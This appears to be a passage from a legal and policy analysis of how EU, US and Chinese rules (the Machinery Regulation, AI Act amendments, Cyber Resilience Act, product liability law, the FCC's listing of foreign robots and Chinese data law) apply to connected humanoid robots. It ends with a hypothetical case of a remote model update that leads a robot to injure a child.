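For an android that counts as machinery, four requirements concern its connections:

- Connecting another device, or communicating with a remote one, must not lead to a hazardous situation.
- The control system has to withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties", where appropriate to the risks.
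- A failed wireless control link must not lead to a hazardous situation.
- The robot has to record changes to its installed software, and it must be possible to trace the versions of its safety software for five years after each upload.

These requirements set goals without specifying how to reach them. Until the EU recognises matching standards, makers have to assess risks using current technical standards, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). To limit their liability, they also have to consider the state of science and technology.

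The regulation also has rules for autonomous mobile machinery, which moves and performs its essential safety functions without constant human control. Such a machine has to stay in a protected zone, detect people, pets and obstacles, or both. Its control system has to perform the safety functions by itself, even when a remote supervisor gives the orders, so a maker can't rely on a remote person to stop a humanoid robot before it hits someone.

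Where relevant, the machine must also have a supervisory function. A remote supervisor may only start it, stop it or move it to a safe position, and only while able to see where it is working. The machine must not be able to operate when this function is inactive. This rule prevents unsupervised work but makes it more likely that a single failure will stop many machines at once. For example, if a cloud outage cut off the supervisors of 10,000 androids, all the androids would have to stop. The regulation doesn't specify whether a remote supervisor is "relevant" in a home where the owner is in the same room.

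1X's remote experts do far more than the regulation allows a supervisor to do, because they steer NEO's hands. They are closer to what the regulation calls a driver. A remote-controlled machine must stop automatically if it receives no valid signal within a set time. The regulation also requires a supervisor to have a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation and movement. If this rule applied to 1X's staff, blurring the people in the picture might be hard to justify.

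The regulation's stopping rules suit androids better than the usual emergency-stop standards do. A machine's motors must normally lose power after a stop, but the regulation exempts the "travelling function". An android uses its leg motors both to travel and to stay upright, so its maker could argue that they may stay powered. Apparently no authority has ruled on this argument.

### When an independent body has to check the robot

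Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves, but an independent body must assess any safety system with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". The assessment covers only that system. For example, a camera system that learns to detect people and stops the robot's arm would need independent assessment, but a planner without a safety function would not.

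The wording leaves open whether a model counts as self-evolving if its maker trains it, freezes it and installs it as an update. Such a model doesn't change while the robot works, but a fleet could have a different model every week, so a reading that included frozen models would fit the risk better.

An update by the maker seldom counts as a "substantial modification", which would require a new assessment. A change counts only if the maker did not foresee or plan it and it adds enough risk to require new protective devices or extra measures for stability or strength. A planned model update therefore does not count, even if it makes the robot behave quite differently. Instead, the maker's original risk assessment has to cover how self-evolving behaviour is likely to develop over the robot's life. If a maker went bankrupt and volunteers replaced its server, their change to an android might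 count as substantial.

### How the AI Act now treats machinery

The EU's AI Act has strict requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, including risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. The EU amended the Act with the Digital Omnibus on AI, which was published on 24 July 2026 and came into force three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

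The final text from the Council of the European Union moves machinery to a part of the AI Act where the requirements for high-risk AI no longer apply directly. The European Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must also reflect the AI Act's rules on monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents.

*What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes the protection as moved rather than dropped. That is a fair description of the plan, but for about 18 months from January 2027, a new humanoid robot has to meet the machinery rules but not the additional AI requirements. Those requirements apply from 2028, the same date as for high-risk AI in other products, so machinery makers don't get more time than others.

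The industry association DIGITALEUROPE welcomed the end of double assessments in *AI omnibus* (2026). It estimates that a typical small or medium-sized company will save up to €600,000 in the first year, but its members benefit from the change. The trade union federation industriAll Europe argues that the move is "not a technical adjustment" and criticises a weaker definition of safety components. Who turns out to be right depends largely on how strict the Commission's new requirements are.

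The new definition of a safety component excludes AI used only for purposes such as convenience or automation, but it still includes AI whose failure would endanger health and safety. A humanoid robot's planner probably qualifies, since its failure could lead the robot to hand a child a bottle of bleach.

A larger gap comes from the second condition for high-risk status, which is that the product must also need a third-party assessment because of risks to health or safety. An android normally needs this assessment only if a self-evolving system performs a safety function. A maker who follows good engineering practice by separating a simple onboard safety controller from the remote planner could therefore avoid high-risk status for the planner. No AI-specific rule would then require evidence that the planner recognises dangerous handovers, even though this evidence is the weakest part of the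 android's safety case.

### Security duties and liability for software

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers products that connect to a device or network. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report severe security incidents and flaws that attackers are exploiting. They must give a first warning within 24 hours and more detail within 72. From 11 December 2027, they may not sell products with known exploitable flaws, and they must provide security updates, normally for at least five years.

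The act treats a maker's cloud service as part of the product if the robot needs it for one of its functions. A missing ownership check like the one in Unitree's cloud would therefore count as a flaw in the robot. The rule probably doesn't cover a search service that the maker doesn't control. The 24-hour duty doesn't apply to a flaw that only a researcher has demonstrated.

The new Product Liability Directive covers compensation for injuries. Member states apply it through their laws to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, and an injured person doesn't have to prove that the maker was negligent. Makers can normally defend themselves by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product was sold. They lose this defence if the defect comes from an update under their control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety.

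The injured person still has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm. A court can order the company to disclose evidence and presume a defect if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect if one is likely but the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove. Without these rules, the injured person would have to explain how a model with billions of parameters produced its output.

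### The American restriction on foreign-made robots

On 28 July 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) added "foreign-produced advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List of equipment that the government considers an unacceptable security risk. The FCC cannot authorise new models of equipment on the list, and companies generally can't import or sell a robot with a radio in the United States without that authorisation.

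K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) gives the definition. The device has to move over the ground and operate at a distance from a person. It has to weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kg), including any docking station. It also needs three components:

- a sensor that perceives its surroundings
- a wired or wireless connection of at least 200 kilobits a second in either direction
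- software, onboard or remote, that controls functions such as navigation, data collection or remote commands.

The law firm Steptoe notes that the software can include an AI model's parameters. Almost any connected humanoid fits this definition, and so do many robot vacuums. Tom's Hardware's *Foreign-made robot vacuums caught up in FCC robot ban* describes the inclusion of vacuums as possibly unintended. Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) interprets the decision differently, because the government's evidence included a flaw that exposed camera feeds and floor plans from thousands of household robots. That description matches the flaw in DJI's vacuums.

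The exemptions for robots already in use are broad. According to an FCC fact sheet (2026), owners can keep their robots, shops can continue to import and sell authorised models, and federal agencies can still buy and use foreign robots. The definition leaves out fixed industrial arms, medical devices and road vehicles that fall under separate rules. Makers can also ask the Department of War for conditional approval if they apply by 1 January 2028.

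### Security measure or industrial policy

The risks the government cites are real. The FCC (2026) quotes a finding that attackers could manipulate a robot's "data and physical operation", and a warning that hostile actors could use robots to watch Americans or take control of the robots remotely. Researchers have demonstrated both kinds of access on robots already on sale. A one-time security test can't rule out a harmful update later, which is a reasonable argument for considering who makes the robot.

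The test for "foreign-produced" depends on where a robot and its components are made, not on its security or who controls its updates. Sidley explains that a robot avoids the restriction only if it is made in the United States and American components account for more than 65% of its component costs. The threshold rises to 75% in 2029. For example, a US-made humanoid with $14,000 of American components out of $20,000 in total, or 70%, would pass in 2028 and fail in 2029, even if its software and security stayed the same. Robots from allied countries face the same restriction as Chinese ones.

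The restriction also misses some insecure robots. It would not cover an American-made humanoid with one key shared by every unit. Shops could keep selling a foreign model with the same weakness if the FCC had already authorised it. Energize Lab's insecure Eiliko would presumably be too light to be covered.

An earlier US rule on connected vehicles matched the stated security concern more closely, because it applied to links with China or Russia and phased in its bans. The robot decision applies to every foreign country and took effect immediately. Companies seeking an exemption must also provide figures for planned hiring, factory space and investment in the United States, a requirement Sidley treats as industrial policy. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* describes the government as using its powers "in novel ways".

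Both readings are partly right. The decision will probably reduce the number of new foreign robots that outsiders could exploit. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese exports of civilian drones to the United States fell by 60 to 70% in a year after the FCC listed the drone maker DJI, although other trade measures may have contributed. But the decision doesn't make any particular robot more secure, and an American-made humanoid hasn't necessarily been tested.

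The decision could have made existing robots less safe, because FCC rules from December 2025 would have barred makers of listed equipment from changing an authorised model, even to install a security patch. On the day it listed the robots, the FCC waived this ban until at least 1 January 2029 for software and firmware updates that reduce harm to consumers. The waiver excludes hardware changes, such as a separate safety controller. It is less clear whether it covers a new planner that mainly adds skills. If the waiver ended without a replacement, owners could keep using their robots but might not get fixes for newly discovered flaws.

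### American product-safety and workplace law

The main federal law for a home android is the Consumer Product Safety Act. A company that learns of a defect that could create a substantial hazard has to tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission, normally within 24 hours, and the agency can seek a recall. These powers mostly help after a danger is known. The FCC decision doesn't set limits on a robot's force, falls or planning mistakes, and apparently no federal safety standard specifically covers home humanoids.

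Employers have a general duty to protect workers from recognised serious hazards. OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, has no separate regulation for robots, so its inspectors often rely on this duty, general machine rules and industry standards. Employers must report a worker's death within eight hours and a worker's hospital admission within 24 hours, but they don't have to report a robot falling if nobody is hurt.

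### Standards and data rules in China

China's national standards system for humanoids isn't itself a law. Chinese law distinguishes mandatory national standards from recommended ones, which a company generally has to follow only if a regulation or contract requires it. Some humanoids on sale may therefore not meet the system's standards.

The Personal Information Protection Law is binding on companies that collect identifiable sound or video through a humanoid robot. They generally need separate consent for sensitive information and a parent's consent for data about a child under 14. The law exempts people who handle information for personal or family purposes, so the owner's use may be exempt while the maker's cloud service is not.

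Since 2021, companies in China have also had to report security flaws in their network products to the industry ministry within two days. Unlike the EU's 24-hour rule, this requirement covers flaws that nobody has exploited. It could speed up repairs, but it also gives the state early knowledge of weaknesses in robots sold abroad. That partly supports the American concern about where a robot's maker is based, though it doesn't show that anyone has misused such a report.

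### Which connections the laws reach

| Rule | Cloud inference | Live knowledge source | Data platforms and updates | Connected devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | A failed control link must not create a hazard | No rule on whether pages are correct | Records of installed software | A connection must not create a hazard |
| AI requirements for machinery, due by August 2028 | Only for high-risk AI | Indirectly, through accuracy requirements | Monitoring and incident reports | No specific rule |
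| Cyber Resilience Act | Covers the maker's own cloud service | Usually excludes outside websites | Requires security updates | Covers each connected product |
| Product Liability Directive | Covers a service the robot needs to function | Doesn't treat information as a product | Covers harmful and missing updates | Covers defective devices |
| FCC decision | Remote software counts in the definition | No rule | Temporary waiver for protective updates | No security requirement |
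| Chinese data and flaw rules | Cover personal data sent to servers | No specific rule for robots | Cover data collection and flaw reports | Cover flaws in network products |

Live internet data has the least legal protection. None of these laws directly requires an online ingredient list to be correct when an android reads it. Food law or negligence law might apply to whoever published the list, but the robot maker would still have to design the robot to handle incorrect pages.

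### A remote update that injures a child

Suppose a family in Lyon buys a humanoid robot in 2027. Its planning model runs on servers owned by a company other than the manufacturer, and in March 2028 that company replaces the model overnight. The next morning, the robot hands a four-year-old a mug of hot tea, which the old model had always refused to do, and the tea scalds her.

The parents could seek compensation from the robot maker under the new liability rules. If the maker had authorised the other company to supply updates, it could not defend itself by showing that the android was safe when sold. The parents could probably also claim against the model company. They would want the test results for both versions and the planner's records.

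Those records might not show the change that caused the injury, even if the robot complies with the record-keeping rules. The Machinery Regulation requires evidence of changes to software installed on the robot, but this model was on a server. The planner may also fall outside the rules on safety software. A careful maker would store the model's version number with every plan.

If a humanoid robot caused an accident without being hacked, regulators might learn little about it through cybersecurity rules. The EU AI Act's incident reporting requirements would not yet apply to machinery, and after August 2028 they would apply only if the AI system that plans the robot's actions counted as high-risk. The EU's General Product Safety Regulation would still require the manufacturer to report the accident if it seriously harmed someone's health.

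In the United States, the FCC decision would not help the family, wherever the android was made. The maker might have to notify the Consumer Product Safety Commission, and the parents could sue under state law. US courts have not settled whether software that runs as an online service is a product, so the parents might have to prove that one of the companies was negligent.

China's Civil Code makes producers liable for injuries from defective products and requires them to warn customers or recall a product if they discover a defect after selling it. The robot maker would be the obvious defendant. The remote AI model may not count as a product in its own right, which matters if the robot maker has gone bankrupt and only the model company can pay.
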